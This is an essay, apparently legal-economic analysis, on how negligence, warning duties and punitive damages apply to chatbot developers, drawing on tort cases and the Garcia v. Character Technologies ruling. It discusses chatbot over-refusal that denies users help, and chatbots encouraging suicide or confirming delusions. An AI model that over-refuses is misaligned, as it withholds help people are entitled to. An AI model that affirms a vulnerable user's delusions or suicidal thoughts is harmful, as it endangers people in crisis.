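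The same comparison shows when the company may stop. Suppose each further $50 million would halve the remaining deaths. If we again count only one year's benefit, the company should pay for five fixes. The fifth would prevent about 8 deaths, worth $81 million. A sixth would prevent about 4 deaths, worth $41 million, and the company could reasonably leave it out. After five fixes, about 8 people a year would still die, and the rate of unsafe responses in crisis conversations would have fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,200. The company could defend this remaining risk under the formula, but only until someone finds a cheaper way to reduce it.

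### Costs that fall on every user

Now suppose the company could instead halve the deaths by having the chatbot break off and show a crisis message whenever a conversation looks worrying. This safeguard wrongly interrupts 1 percent of all conversations, and each interruption costs the user 10 cents' worth of time and annoyance. An average user has 520 conversations a year, so the yearly cost per user is 52 cents. The benefit per user is $13, which is $1.3 billion divided by 100 million users.

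| | 100 million users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 130 | 0.013 |
| Value at $10 million per death | $1.3 billion | $130,000 |
| One-off fix | $50 million | $50 million |
| Wrong interruptions, per year | $52 million | $5,200 |

The benefits of the interruptions outweigh their burdens. The company's size doesn't affect this comparison, because the benefits and burdens grow together.

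Simons makes a similar distinction with two bus drivers. One carries a full bus on Monday and a single passenger on Tuesday, and most people would expect her to drive equally carefully on both days. He suggests this is because every passenger gains a little from a faster journey, so the benefits rise along with the risks. The other driver passes pedestrians after a parade. She should drive more slowly past a thick crowd than a few stragglers, even if each pedestrian faces the same risk, because the pedestrians gain nothing from her speed.

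John Oberdiek, whom Simons quotes, thinks people in a tower block should not get more protection than a family in a house merely because more of them are at risk. Users of a small chatbot could likewise object to getting less protection than users of a large one. But equal protection would mean either making the small company spend $50 million to prevent one death every 77 years, or excusing the large company from preventing 130 deaths a year.

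### Refusals and lost help

The 52 cents may be much too low, because users may lose something important, and not just be annoyed, when a chatbot over-refuses by declining or breaking off when it could safely have helped. The safeguard in the example would interrupt 10 million conversations a week by mistake, or 4 million for every death it prevented. It would stop being worthwhile if each mistaken interruption cost users more than $2.50.

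An average interruption rate also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. Nurses, crime novelists and bereaved parents have many conversations that an automated system might flag as worrying. If all the interruptions fell on the 1 percent of users who most often discuss illness or death, every conversation those users had would end in an interruption.

The most serious harm a safeguard can cause is a death that the chatbot would have prevented. If, as assumed earlier, one in 20,000 safe responses to people in crisis prevents a death, a safeguard that blocks a tenth of those responses will cause about 26 deaths a year, far fewer than the 130 it prevents. It would have to block about half of the safe responses before it did more harm than good. If one safe response in 2,000 prevents a death, that threshold falls to about 5 percent.

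Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, calls such choices "risk-risk" tradeoffs and lists the legal rules for them among the areas that need reform. In principle, the lost help belongs in B, and a company that has measured it can use it as a defence. But courts are likely to hear mainly from people harmed by an answer. Someone who received no answer may never learn that a better response was possible, and would struggle to prove that it would have changed anything. Liability could therefore push developers towards refusing too much, unless they keep good evidence of the help users lose through refusals.

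### Disputed figures

Each side can choose figures that suit it. The least certain figure is the chance that an unsafe response causes a death. If that chance were one in 20,000, halving the deaths would save 1.3 lives a year, worth 13 cents per user. The one-off fix would still pay for itself in about four years, but the interruptions would cost four times as much as they were worth. Whether a safeguard that burdens users is reasonable can therefore depend on that chance, but it makes little difference to the case for a cheap fix at a large company.

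The value of a death is a moral judgement as well as an economic one. Simons mentions the cost-benefit analysis in the litigation over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in crashes, which used a government figure of $200,000 per life from 1972. He considers that low even after adjusting for inflation. With that figure, the invented chatbot's interruptions would no longer be worth 52 cents a user. (Juries may also react badly to a company that has made such a calculation at all.)

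A company can exaggerate the burden of a precaution by measuring it at the wrong time. Simons suspects that the Pinto analysis overstated the cost of a safer car because it priced a shield fitted after sale, when thinking harder about the tank's position beforehand was the better precaution. A developer could make the same mistake by pricing an emergency retraining after release. Simons also cites a comment in the 1998 Restatement that courts should ignore effects on corporate earnings when they judge a design. So a company probably could not count the revenue it would lose if a safer chatbot held its users' attention for less time.

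### Small benefits to many people and the deaths of a few

Some tort theorists reject weighing total costs against total benefits when lives are at stake. Simons discusses an example adapted from the legal scholar Gregory Keating and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a technician during a World Cup broadcast to a billion people, and the only way to save his life is to interrupt the match for half an hour. If a life is worth $10 million, adding up the losses would favor letting him die as long as the interruption cost each viewer more than one cent. Keating replies that inconveniences to separate people, however many, do not add up to a death. On his view, the annoyance of 10 million interrupted users could not justify leaving out a safeguard that saves lives.

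Other theorists start from the relationship between the person who creates a risk and the person exposed to it. Ernest Weinrib likens refusing to reduce a risk to treating the world as a dumping ground. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) describes an approach that compares the risks the parties impose on each other instead of weighing total costs and benefits. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a chatbot's users pose no comparable danger to its developer. This approach would therefore favour the users even if the developer's precautions were cost-effective.

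A complete ban on trading risks to life for convenience would prohibit too much. Almost nobody thinks the law must hold all traffic below 50 miles an hour, although slower driving would save lives and the main loss would be convenience. Simons adds that people accept fizzy drinks despite the tiny chance that a bottle will explode and kill someone. Scanlon has conceded that his own principle seems to condemn ordinary driving and construction, and Keating accepts that such tradeoffs are sometimes permissible.

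Simons's own answer is to keep the formula but ask who benefits from the risk. A patient who chooses surgery bears the risk and also gets the benefit, so adding the two together is fair to that patient. Someone walking past a sports ground gets nothing from the game and, in his view, may deserve a better fence than the spectators inside. One way to express this is to put a thumb on the scale:

B < n × P × L, where n is greater than 1.

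A person in crisis benefits from having a chatbot to talk to, but most of the benefit of uninterrupted conversations goes to other users. A stranger whom a deluded user attacks may get no benefit. If n were 2, the company would have to accept interruptions costing up to $26 per user a year, compared with $13 under the ordinary formula.

Simons admits that no principle fixes the value of n, and courts would have to decide when to apply it. It would not change the result in the main example, because the benefit of the interruptions is already 25 times their cost. It would matter in cases where the benefit and cost are closer, particularly those with victims who never used the chatbot.

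### Industry custom

A developer may argue that it followed industry custom. Custom is useful evidence because a precaution everybody takes is affordable, while one that nobody takes may be impractical. In *Bolton*, Lord Oaksey relied partly on the fact that sports clubs and pedestrians usually treated stray balls as a negligible risk. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand suggested that custom might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

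But a whole industry can be careless. Hand also cited an 1843 decision about a schooner that broke loose in a gale and ran down another ship. The judge held the schooner liable because its owners had left nobody aboard, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in the harbour. Custom is an especially weak guide for chatbots because it may be only what a few companies happened to do before a particular release. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a developer's choice of tests and safeguards was reasonable ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. Fathom argues that developers may learn little from such a late verdict about what they should be doing by then.

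Custom has much more force in professions such as medicine and law. A jury in a malpractice case normally decides only whether the professional departed from customary practice, not whether the practice was reasonable. Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that an occupation should get this treatment only if its work requires subjective judgement, that judgement carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and society depends on the service.

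Choi doubts that people who build AI models qualify for malpractice rules yet. They make judgements about matters such as training data, but he expects expert knowledge to become more uniform than in ordinary software development. He also thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI as it depends on software. He therefore prefers strict liability for now, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would move to ordinary negligence where experts can agree on basic standards, and to malpractice rules where they cannot.

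The last condition has become easier for developers to meet, since hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, although wide use doesn't make chatbots necessary. If courts treated developers as professionals, an unsafe response rate of 1 percent could be acceptable just because competitors' practices led to the same rate. That would be a poor result, because companies in this industry all face the same pressure to release products quickly.

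### Which comparison is fair?

Suppose the average chatbot gives an unsafe response in 2 percent of crisis conversations, the best available one in 0.2 percent, and a trained human counsellor in 0.5 percent. The invented chatbot, at 1 percent, is safer than the average chatbot but less safe than the best one or the counsellor. The outcome of a case against its developer may depend on which of these comparisons the jury hears.

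Choi's notes record several proposals. Ryan Abbott would treat an AI system like a person and judge its act instead of its design, which suggests that a system as careful as a reasonable human might create no liability. Mark Geistfeld suggests that the maker of a self-driving car should not be liable if the car is at least twice as safe as a human driver. By that standard, the chatbot would need a failure rate of 0.25 percent or less. Bryant Walker Smith expects courts to ask whether a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. Choi criticises approaches that judge the system in isolation and pay little attention to how people built it.

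In a negligence case, the best available system is usually the most informative comparison, because it can reveal a precaution that the defendant could have taken. The average is only evidence of custom. But a developer is not negligent just because a competitor's system fails less often. The competitor may have achieved its 0.2 percent failure rate by refusing to discuss illness at all, or by spending more than the improvement was worth. The claimant still has to identify what the competitor did differently and show that it was worth adopting.

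Comparing a chatbot with a professional is more difficult. Counsellors make mistakes too, but they can also notice silence, telephone a relative or arrange a visit. Many people who use a chatbot at three in the morning would not otherwise be talking to a counsellor. The comparison is more persuasive if the company advertises the chatbot as a substitute for one. Even if a chatbot were safer than a counsellor, that would not explain why its developer left out an inexpensive safeguard.

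### Carelessness without a defective product

A claimant might argue that the company was careless to delay releasing a safer model it already had. In August 2026 the Supreme Court of California rejected a similar claim about medicines in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, with Justice Groban writing for the majority. Gilead Sciences had sold an HIV drug called TDF since 2001 and had begun testing an alternative, TAF. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval for it in 2015. Patients who had suffered kidney, bone or tooth injuries from TDF alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and had delayed it to make more money from both drugs. Gilead denied this. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, but a lower appeals court had allowed their negligence claim to proceed.

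Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules, backing Gilead* reports that the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to one, ending thousands of claims. The court held that a drug manufacturer owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to bring a possibly safer one to market. Groban's two main reasons were that a manufacturer can't reliably know from early trials that a new drug is safer, and that a duty to continue developing it would force companies to spend heavily on later trials and could distort their research priorities.

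Gilead's early trial of TAF lasted 14 days, and only 20 patients received the new drug. A side effect that affected one patient in ten would have had a 12 percent chance of appearing in none of them. Injuries that were rarer or slower to develop would have been almost impossible to detect.

The court did not decide whether a manufacturer can ever be negligent without selling a defective product. Groban expressed substantial doubt, because claimants could avoid the established tests for defects by alleging that the company had acted unreasonably. He assumed for the sake of argument that a wider duty might exist, but rejected the claim on grounds of foreseeability and public policy. The law firm Gibson Dunn's commentary, *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers*, stresses that the reasoning depends heavily on the lack of large-scale trials and regulatory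 approval for TAF.

A chatbot developer could use the decision to resist a claim that it should have finished an experimental model sooner. The argument would be weaker if the safer model was ready, because a developer can roughly forecast a finished model's failures by replay and does not need a drug regulator's approval. The decision would also help a developer less if it had left a safeguard out of a chatbot it was already selling. A claimant could argue that the chatbot was defective because adding the safeguard would have been a safer alternative design. Gilead's patients had given up the chance to argue that their drug was defective. If the court classified the chatbot as a service, the claimant would not need to prove a defect.

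## What changes once a company knows that its product will harm a few users?

A company can take every reasonable precaution and still know that its product will hurt somebody. That knowledge may oblige the company to warn people, keep watching for harm and act on what it finds. A jury may also later hear what the company knew, as evidence against it.

### A risk of one in a million

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and he never regained the use of his legs. The vaccine contained live virus, and Wyeth Laboratories had made it as intended. Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had put the risk of polio from this type of vaccine at less than one case per million doses. Most of the cases were in adults, so his advisers recommended limiting mass campaigns to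 children.

Nobody told Davis about the risk. Wyeth had included the information in a leaflet that came with each bottle of 100 doses, but neither Davis nor the pharmacist who gave the vaccine read it. Wyeth's salesman, who managed the campaign, had told the local medical society about the announcement, but the advertising posters did not mention any risk. The trial judge dismissed the claim that Wyeth had failed to warn Davis, and the jury found for Wyeth on the remaining claims.

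In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial. The judges accepted that a vaccine may be worth selling despite an unavoidable danger, but they rejected Wyeth's argument that a risk below one in a million was too small to mention. In the judges' view, a manufacturer must weigh the severity and likelihood of the possible injury and the purpose of the product, and must give a warning if the result calls for a real choice by the user or his doctor. Even a tiny risk can meet this test if the injury is death or paralysis.

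The judges thought Davis had faced a real choice. The Surgeon General's report predicted about 0.9 natural polio cases per million people over 20 for 1962, so Davis was about as likely to catch polio without the vaccine as from it. Friedman, in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, criticises this reasoning. One weakness is that 0.9 in a million was the risk for a single year, while a vaccine can protect someone for many years. Vaccination may well have been the better choice, particularly as Davis had young children and health officials especially recommended it for parents. But this error does not undermine the court's main holding that neither Wyeth nor the medical society could make that choice for him.

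One judge dissented because Wyeth had informed the medical society, which ran the clinics. For prescription drugs, a warning to the doctor is normally enough. The majority thought this case was different because no doctor had considered whether the vaccine suited each person. In 1974, another federal appeals court followed *Davis* in a case where a nurse had read the leaflet but not passed on the warning, according to LSU Law's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*.

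An average user of the invented chatbot has a 2.6 in a million chance per year of dying because of an unsafe response, which is higher than the vaccine's risk per dose. The chance is 50 in a million in a single crisis conversation. Users also reach the chatbot without going through a doctor. A court that followed *Davis* would probably require a warning, although the decision was only a federal court's prediction of Montana law and does not bind other states.

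### Users who are unusually vulnerable

The best-developed rule on vulnerable users concerns allergies. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 rule on defective products, a seller must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and they would not know of the danger or expect to find the ingredient in the product. This duty applies only if the seller knew about the problem or could have discovered it with reasonable skill. Sellers do not have to warn about common allergies, such as those to eggs or strawberries, because people who have them usually know.

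Some courts have required warnings for very small groups, although "substantial" suggests a minimum number. The Ninth Circuit cited a case about a deodorant that endangered only a minuscule share of its users. The court in that case held that numbers alone do not always decide whether a company has to warn.

Users prone to psychosis or suicide would probably count as a substantial group. By OpenAI's estimates, they are a fraction of a percent of weekly users but number more than a million. Someone with a strawberry allergy knows that he has it, but a person in his first episode of psychosis may not know that he is ill, and the illness may convince him that the chatbot is right. Strawberries are therefore a poor comparison for a developer who might argue that news reports have made the danger common knowledge.

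The allergy rule helps decide whether the company should have given a warning. The "thin skull" rule about fragile victims applies only after a court has found the company liable. Suppose a chatbot confirms the delusions of a user with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, who then spends three months in hospital. If the company was careless, it must pay for the injury it caused, even though a healthier person would have suffered none. The user's illness does not prove that the company was careless, but if the company knew that many such people used its chatbot, reasonable care included planning for them.

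### What a warning can and can't do

A warning such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" is too vague to help anyone make the choice that the *Davis* judges had in mind. A more useful warning would say that the chatbot has sometimes encouraged suicidal thoughts or agreed with delusions, and that the risk may be higher in long conversations. It would list the people most at risk, such as those with a history of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and give a crisis line number. If the company knows that 1 percent of its responses to people in crisis are unsafe, the warning could include that figure.

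A warning's usefulness also depends on when users see it. A warning at sign-up reaches most people while they are well enough to consider it and tell their families about it, but they may have forgotten it a year later. A message during a crisis conversation arrives when it is needed, but the user may be too unwell to act on it.

The commentary to the 1965 rule lets a seller assume that people will read and follow a warning, so a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Under the stricter 1998 Restatement, a warning does not excuse a manufacturer for leaving in a danger that it could reasonably have designed out of the product.

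The stricter rule makes more sense for chatbots. If 10 percent of users in crisis followed a warning and stopped using the hypothetical chatbot, that would prevent 26 of the 260 deaths a year, but those users would also lose whatever help the chatbot gave them. The $50 million fix from the earlier example would prevent 130 deaths without requiring anything of people in crisis. A warning is a reasonable response to the risk that remains after such fixes, but it does nothing for a stranger whom a deluded user attacks, because the stranger never saw it.

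### Duties after release

Wyeth did not have to warn anyone when it began selling the polio vaccine in 1962, because nobody yet knew of the risk. Between 700,000 and 1 million people around the world had taken the vaccine in trials before it went on sale in the United States. If it caused one case of polio per million people, even a trial of a million would have had a 63 percent chance of including at least one case. The Ninth Circuit held that the duty to warn arose later, when experience revealed the danger.

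Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would. Courts consider how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people affected, whether those people already know about the risk, and whether a warning can reach them. Sellers generally don't have to recall a product unless a law or regulator requires it, but a seller that starts a recall must carry it out carefully.

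These limits suit products that the seller no longer possesses. In 2014, General Motors had to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, at an estimated cost of $100 million. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) calculated that an earlier recall would have been worth the cost. He valued the 13 deaths that GM acknowledged at $9.1 million each, or $118 million in total. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had certified 50 death claims, which would raise the total to $455 million.

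A chatbot company can message all its users and change the model overnight, and restoring the previous version might cost very little. Because the company still runs the product, a claimant could argue that it was careless each day it kept a dangerous model in service, and would not need to rely on a duty to recall.

The company first has to notice the problem. Suppose, as before, that an update triples the invented chatbot's unsafe responses. Each day of delay then causes more than one extra death. The company can't wait for reports of deaths, because it may never receive most of them, but it can check a random sample of 1,000 crisis conversations a day. The update would raise the number containing an unsafe response from about 10 to about 30. Chance would almost never produce an increase that large, so the company could know within a day or two.

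Withdrawing a model can also harm users, because the old version may have its own faults and shutting the service down would deprive people of help. The company might instead send only crisis conversations to the old model while it repairs the new one. If its tests conflict with data from real users, as OpenAI's did for one of the GPT-5.6 models, reasonable care would at least include finding out which was right.

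### The Ford Pinto and its memo

On 28 May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with permanent disfigurement.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles an hour. A stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more space around the tank would have cost $15.30 a car in total and allowed the tank to survive a similar crash at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had overseen crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money. The jury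 awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

The case is better known for a Ford memo on the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures:

Benefit: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burn injuries × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million.

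Cost: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137 million.

On these figures, the safer design would have cost almost three times as much as it was worth. The cost and benefit would have been equal if Ford had valued each death at about $690,000.

This calculation can't have led Ford to decide that letting Pinto owners burn was cheaper than fixing the car, as the popular story claims. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, after the crash, and it concerned leaks when cars roll over, not when another car hits them from behind. It covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected the story in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged 'Ford'*, from a blog critical of litigation, Schwartz found that Ford had prepared the memo for federal safety regulators using their own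 value for a life, and that the Pinto's overall safety record was typical of cars in its class.

Viscusi gives a somewhat different account. He traces the $200,000 to typical court awards and writes that lawyers used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But the appeals court relied on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and company reports from 1970 and 1971 when it set out what Ford's managers had known.

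Ford may still have been careless despite Schwartz's correction. A car can be as safe overall as its competitors and still have a fuel tank that its maker should have fixed for a few dollars.

### How jurors react to risk calculations

General Motors had a similar memo, in which one of its engineers estimated in 1973 that fatal fuel fires cost $2.40 per car on the road, again valuing each death at $200,000. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard that moving the fuel tank of a Chevrolet Malibu would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded six burned people $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror complained afterwards that GM treated people like statistics. The trial judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

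Viscusi wanted to know whether jurors were punishing companies for bad calculations or for calculating at all. In his first experiment, he gave 489 adults eligible for jury service a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $40 million and prevented ten deaths, or $4 million per life. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done before it rejected the design. A second experiment tested two more versions on 206 people. The table gives the results he reports.

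| What the company did | Share who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the amount of the court's compensation | no change | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | no reduction | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
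| Analysis, with an explanation of how earlier ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company in the third row had done what an economist would recommend. It used the government's value of a life, and the safer design cost more than that per life saved. Under the Hand formula it would not have been careless. Yet the median award was ten times higher than for a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that people treated the company's own figure as a starting point and went higher to make sure the punishment hurt. (In the abstract of his original study, Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, also reported that analysis made punitive damages more frequent, which doesn't quite match his later account.)

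These people answered a survey individually, whereas jurors hear from both sides and argue about the verdict, so real juries might do better or worse. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputed related research in which Reid Hastie and Viscusi argued that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages.

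Research on mock jurors is bad news for chatbot companies. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that mock jurors made their largest errors in applying negligence rules when the chance of an accident was low and the loss was large. State judges made fewer mistakes. Better instructions may not solve the problem, because Viscusi (2002) found in *Punitive Damages* that people were unable or unwilling to follow instructions designed to produce economically sensible awards.

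These cases are difficult partly because jurors meet the victim but not the people the company's decision helped. Judge Frank Easterbrook made this point in a case about a passenger who was injured when someone else pressed an escalator's emergency stop button. The injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability", while jurors don't see the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find.

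The invented company in the earlier example could reasonably leave out the sixth $50 million safeguard, which would cost 50 cents per user and prevent only about four deaths a year. But the family of one of those four people could tell the jury that the company had let him die to save 50 cents. Judging by the last row of the table, the company's best response would be to show how it had acted on its other calculations, including by paying for the first five safeguards.

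### When knowledge justifies punitive damages

Punitive damages require more than carelessness. In California a claimant can obtain them by proving malice, which includes a conscious disregard of probable injury to others. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that drunk driving could meet this standard. Most drunk drivers injure nobody on a given trip, so an injury can apparently count as "probable" even when a single trip is unlikely to cause one.

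Ford argued in *Grimshaw* that the jury instructions were too broad because they referred to "possible" results. Almost every design has some possible danger and some safer alternative, so nearly any manufacturer could be found malicious under that wording. The California Court of Appeal agreed that "probable" was more accurate, but thought the error had made no difference because the claimants had argued that injuries were virtually certain. The court also refused to require clear and convincing evidence of malice, but claimants must now provide it, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*.

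The appeals court also counted it against Ford that the design endangered thousands of Pinto buyers. Knowing that a product will kill some users, without knowing which ones, can therefore count towards punitive damages, even though it would not usually make the deaths intentional. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot company that can forecast injuries among its users.

Knowing that a product will harm a few users should not by itself count as disregarding their safety. The *Grimshaw* jury had heard that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. If the invented company had paid for all five worthwhile fixes, it would still know that about eight users a year would die, but it would not be disregarding them. A company that had refused to spend the first $50 million, knowing that the money would prevent 130 deaths a year, would be in much the same position as Ford.

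Viscusi would base damages on the chance that a company has to pay. If it always has to pay for the deaths it wrongfully causes, compensation and punitive damages together should equal the economic value of a life. If it has to pay for only one death in ten, they should equal ten times that value, to make up for the nine deaths it doesn't pay for. Many chatbot deaths may never lead to a claim, since families don't always see the conversations. With a life valued at $10 million and one successful claim for every ten deaths, the total would be $100 million per successful claim. Courts have not adopted this method.

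### Is it safer not to know?

If written evidence of a risk can multiply the damages, a company may decide not to look for the risk. Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law rewards this choice. People who become ill years after exposure to a chemical must prove that it can cause their illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, but any harm it finds will help claimants to sue. If it does no research, usually nobody else will, and claims fail for lack of evidence. At the time, no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of chemicals on the market. Thorough testing did not reliably protect a manufacturer.

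Wagner distinguishes between gaps in knowledge that a company could have filled and gaps that science can't fill. She quotes a calculation that researchers would need to feed a chemical to three million animals, and keep another three million for comparison, to show that it causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. The 3/n rule also gives three million test conversations for a chatbot. A large developer can afford that many, so it can usually find out how often its chatbot gives unsafe answers, but it's harder to find out how often those answers cause a death.

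She acknowledges that her argument is weaker for injuries that appear at once or have a distinctive cause, because victims can prove causation without the manufacturer's research. Some chatbot cases are closer to this exception, since records of the conversations exist and the injury may follow within hours. Delusions that build up over months are more like the slow illnesses she had in mind.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane similarly argues that ordinary people can't reliably predict how AI systems will misbehave, partly because the systems sound human without behaving like humans. Developers could predict much more with enough time and money, but have the least incentive to try. Rane proposes that courts presume both that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut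 these presumptions by publishing analyses of the model's behaviour, letting independent testers examine it on a representative sample of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can check.

This would provide the reward for testing that Wagner found missing from the law. But the second presumption would cover almost every general-purpose chatbot, because some users will always turn to it in a crisis. Rane also wants the published analyses to cover the full scope of the model's behaviour, but no developer can cover the rarest failures. A workable version would have to specify how rare a failure the developer must look for.

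Existing law limits how much a company can gain by not knowing about a danger, because negligence and the duty to warn both cover dangers that it should have discovered. A claimant must then show what reasonable testing would have revealed, which is often impossible for a chemical that nobody studied. With a chatbot, an expert could run the tests years later if the company has kept the model. Among mock jurors, 85 percent wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. A company can still benefit from not knowing, however, because its own records can turn an ordinary negligence case into one about conscious disregard.

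Viscusi thinks General Motors had learned from earlier verdicts to stop asking questions about safety, though he admits that nobody has established the link. He found no sign that it had analysed the risks of its ignition switch. The company told staff to avoid the word "defect", and managers had a habit known as the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and then did nothing.

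He proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company if it meets certain conditions. The company would have to analyse risks as federal agencies do, using the value the government assigns to a life. If a safety measure failed the cost-benefit test, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the claimant could not introduce it separately. If the measure passed and the company still left it out, the analysis would not be protected. In a stronger version, a regulator would review the analyses, and a company that adopted every worthwhile measure would have a defence against negligence claims.

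A safe harbour of this kind would be easy for chatbot companies to abuse, because the most important number, the share of unsafe responses that cause a death, is unknown. The invented company could make the $50 million fix fail a test based on one year's benefits by assuming that one unsafe response in 20,000 causes a death, instead of one in 200. An independent body would have to set that assumption, or require companies to show their results under several assumptions. It might be better to protect only a company's decision to test its product, for example by barring lawyers from arguing that the testing itself was callous. The jury could still see the results and consider what the company did about them.

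### Has publishing failure rates hurt developers?

There is little evidence so far about what changes once a company knows that its product will harm a few users. Families suing chatbot companies allege that the companies knew of the dangers, and published figures can support that claim. Such figures can also mislead people, as OpenAI's scores on deliberately hard test cases have done.

On the other hand, OpenAI published more detailed figures in 2026, which suggests that its lawyers did not think the first disclosure had been a disaster. Published figures can show that a company was monitoring its product and making it safer. They can also help competitors and outside researchers find better safeguards, although those safeguards may later raise the standard that a court expects.

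The record is not enough to settle the question because developers have not published the most legally dangerous number, how often their chatbots fail people in crisis. Keeping a measured rate private offers a company limited protection, since a claimant can usually demand relevant internal documents during a lawsuit. A jury may also take the secrecy as a sign that the company had something to hide.

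Publishing a failure rate would not necessarily satisfy the duty to warn. A figure on page 40 of a technical report is unlikely to reach someone in crisis, just as the warning in Wyeth's leaflet did not reach Glynn Davis.

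## What have courts decided about injuries linked to chatbots?

Public reports up to early December 2026 show no trial in which an American court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Judges have ruled on whether particular cases may go ahead, and several of the best-known cases have settled. Most of what the public knows about the deaths comes from complaints, which give one side's account.

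The most important ruling so far was on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the claimant would lose even if every allegation were true. The judge must assume the allegations are true, so a claimant who defeats the motion has won only the right to look for evidence and try to prove the case.

| Case | Alleged harm | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
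| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending in California, with no reported ruling on the merits |
| The Soelberg cases | A man killed his mother and himself | Pending in state and federal court |
| Tumbler Ridge cases | School shooting in Canada | 37 complaints filed in federal court |
| Florida State University case | Mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Attorney-general suits | False claims about safety | Filed in at least nine states |

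### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, in what his mother, Megan Garcia, calls an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando allowed most of her claims to proceed.

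Garcia argued that the company owed her son a duty of care through a special relationship, because it controlled the chatbot and aimed it at minors. Conway found no legal authority for this. In Florida, a duty to prevent a person's suicide normally depends on having custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the company did not have custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew the app was dangerous. Conway held that by releasing it to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

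Conway was deciding only whether a duty existed, so she did not need to ask how many users were at risk or how often the characters responded badly.

She also held that Character.AI was a product, but only for some purposes. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and she cited *James v. Meow Media*, the case about the Kentucky school shooting, as an example. Garcia's complaint attacked both what the characters had written and how the company had built the app. It alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like humans. Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing for product liability lawyers, present the ruling as part of a wider shift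 from treating software as a service to treating it as a product. Their summary is fair, but Conway's limit could exclude a claim based only on one harmful sentence.

The claim for failure to warn also survived. The company objected that nothing in the complaint showed that Garcia read warnings or supervised her son's use of technology. In Florida, a person who ignores a warning usually can't claim that the warning's inadequacy caused an injury. But Conway knew of no rule requiring a claimant to plead a history of obeying warnings, and Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. A warning about a chatbot used by children may therefore need to reach a parent to be useful.

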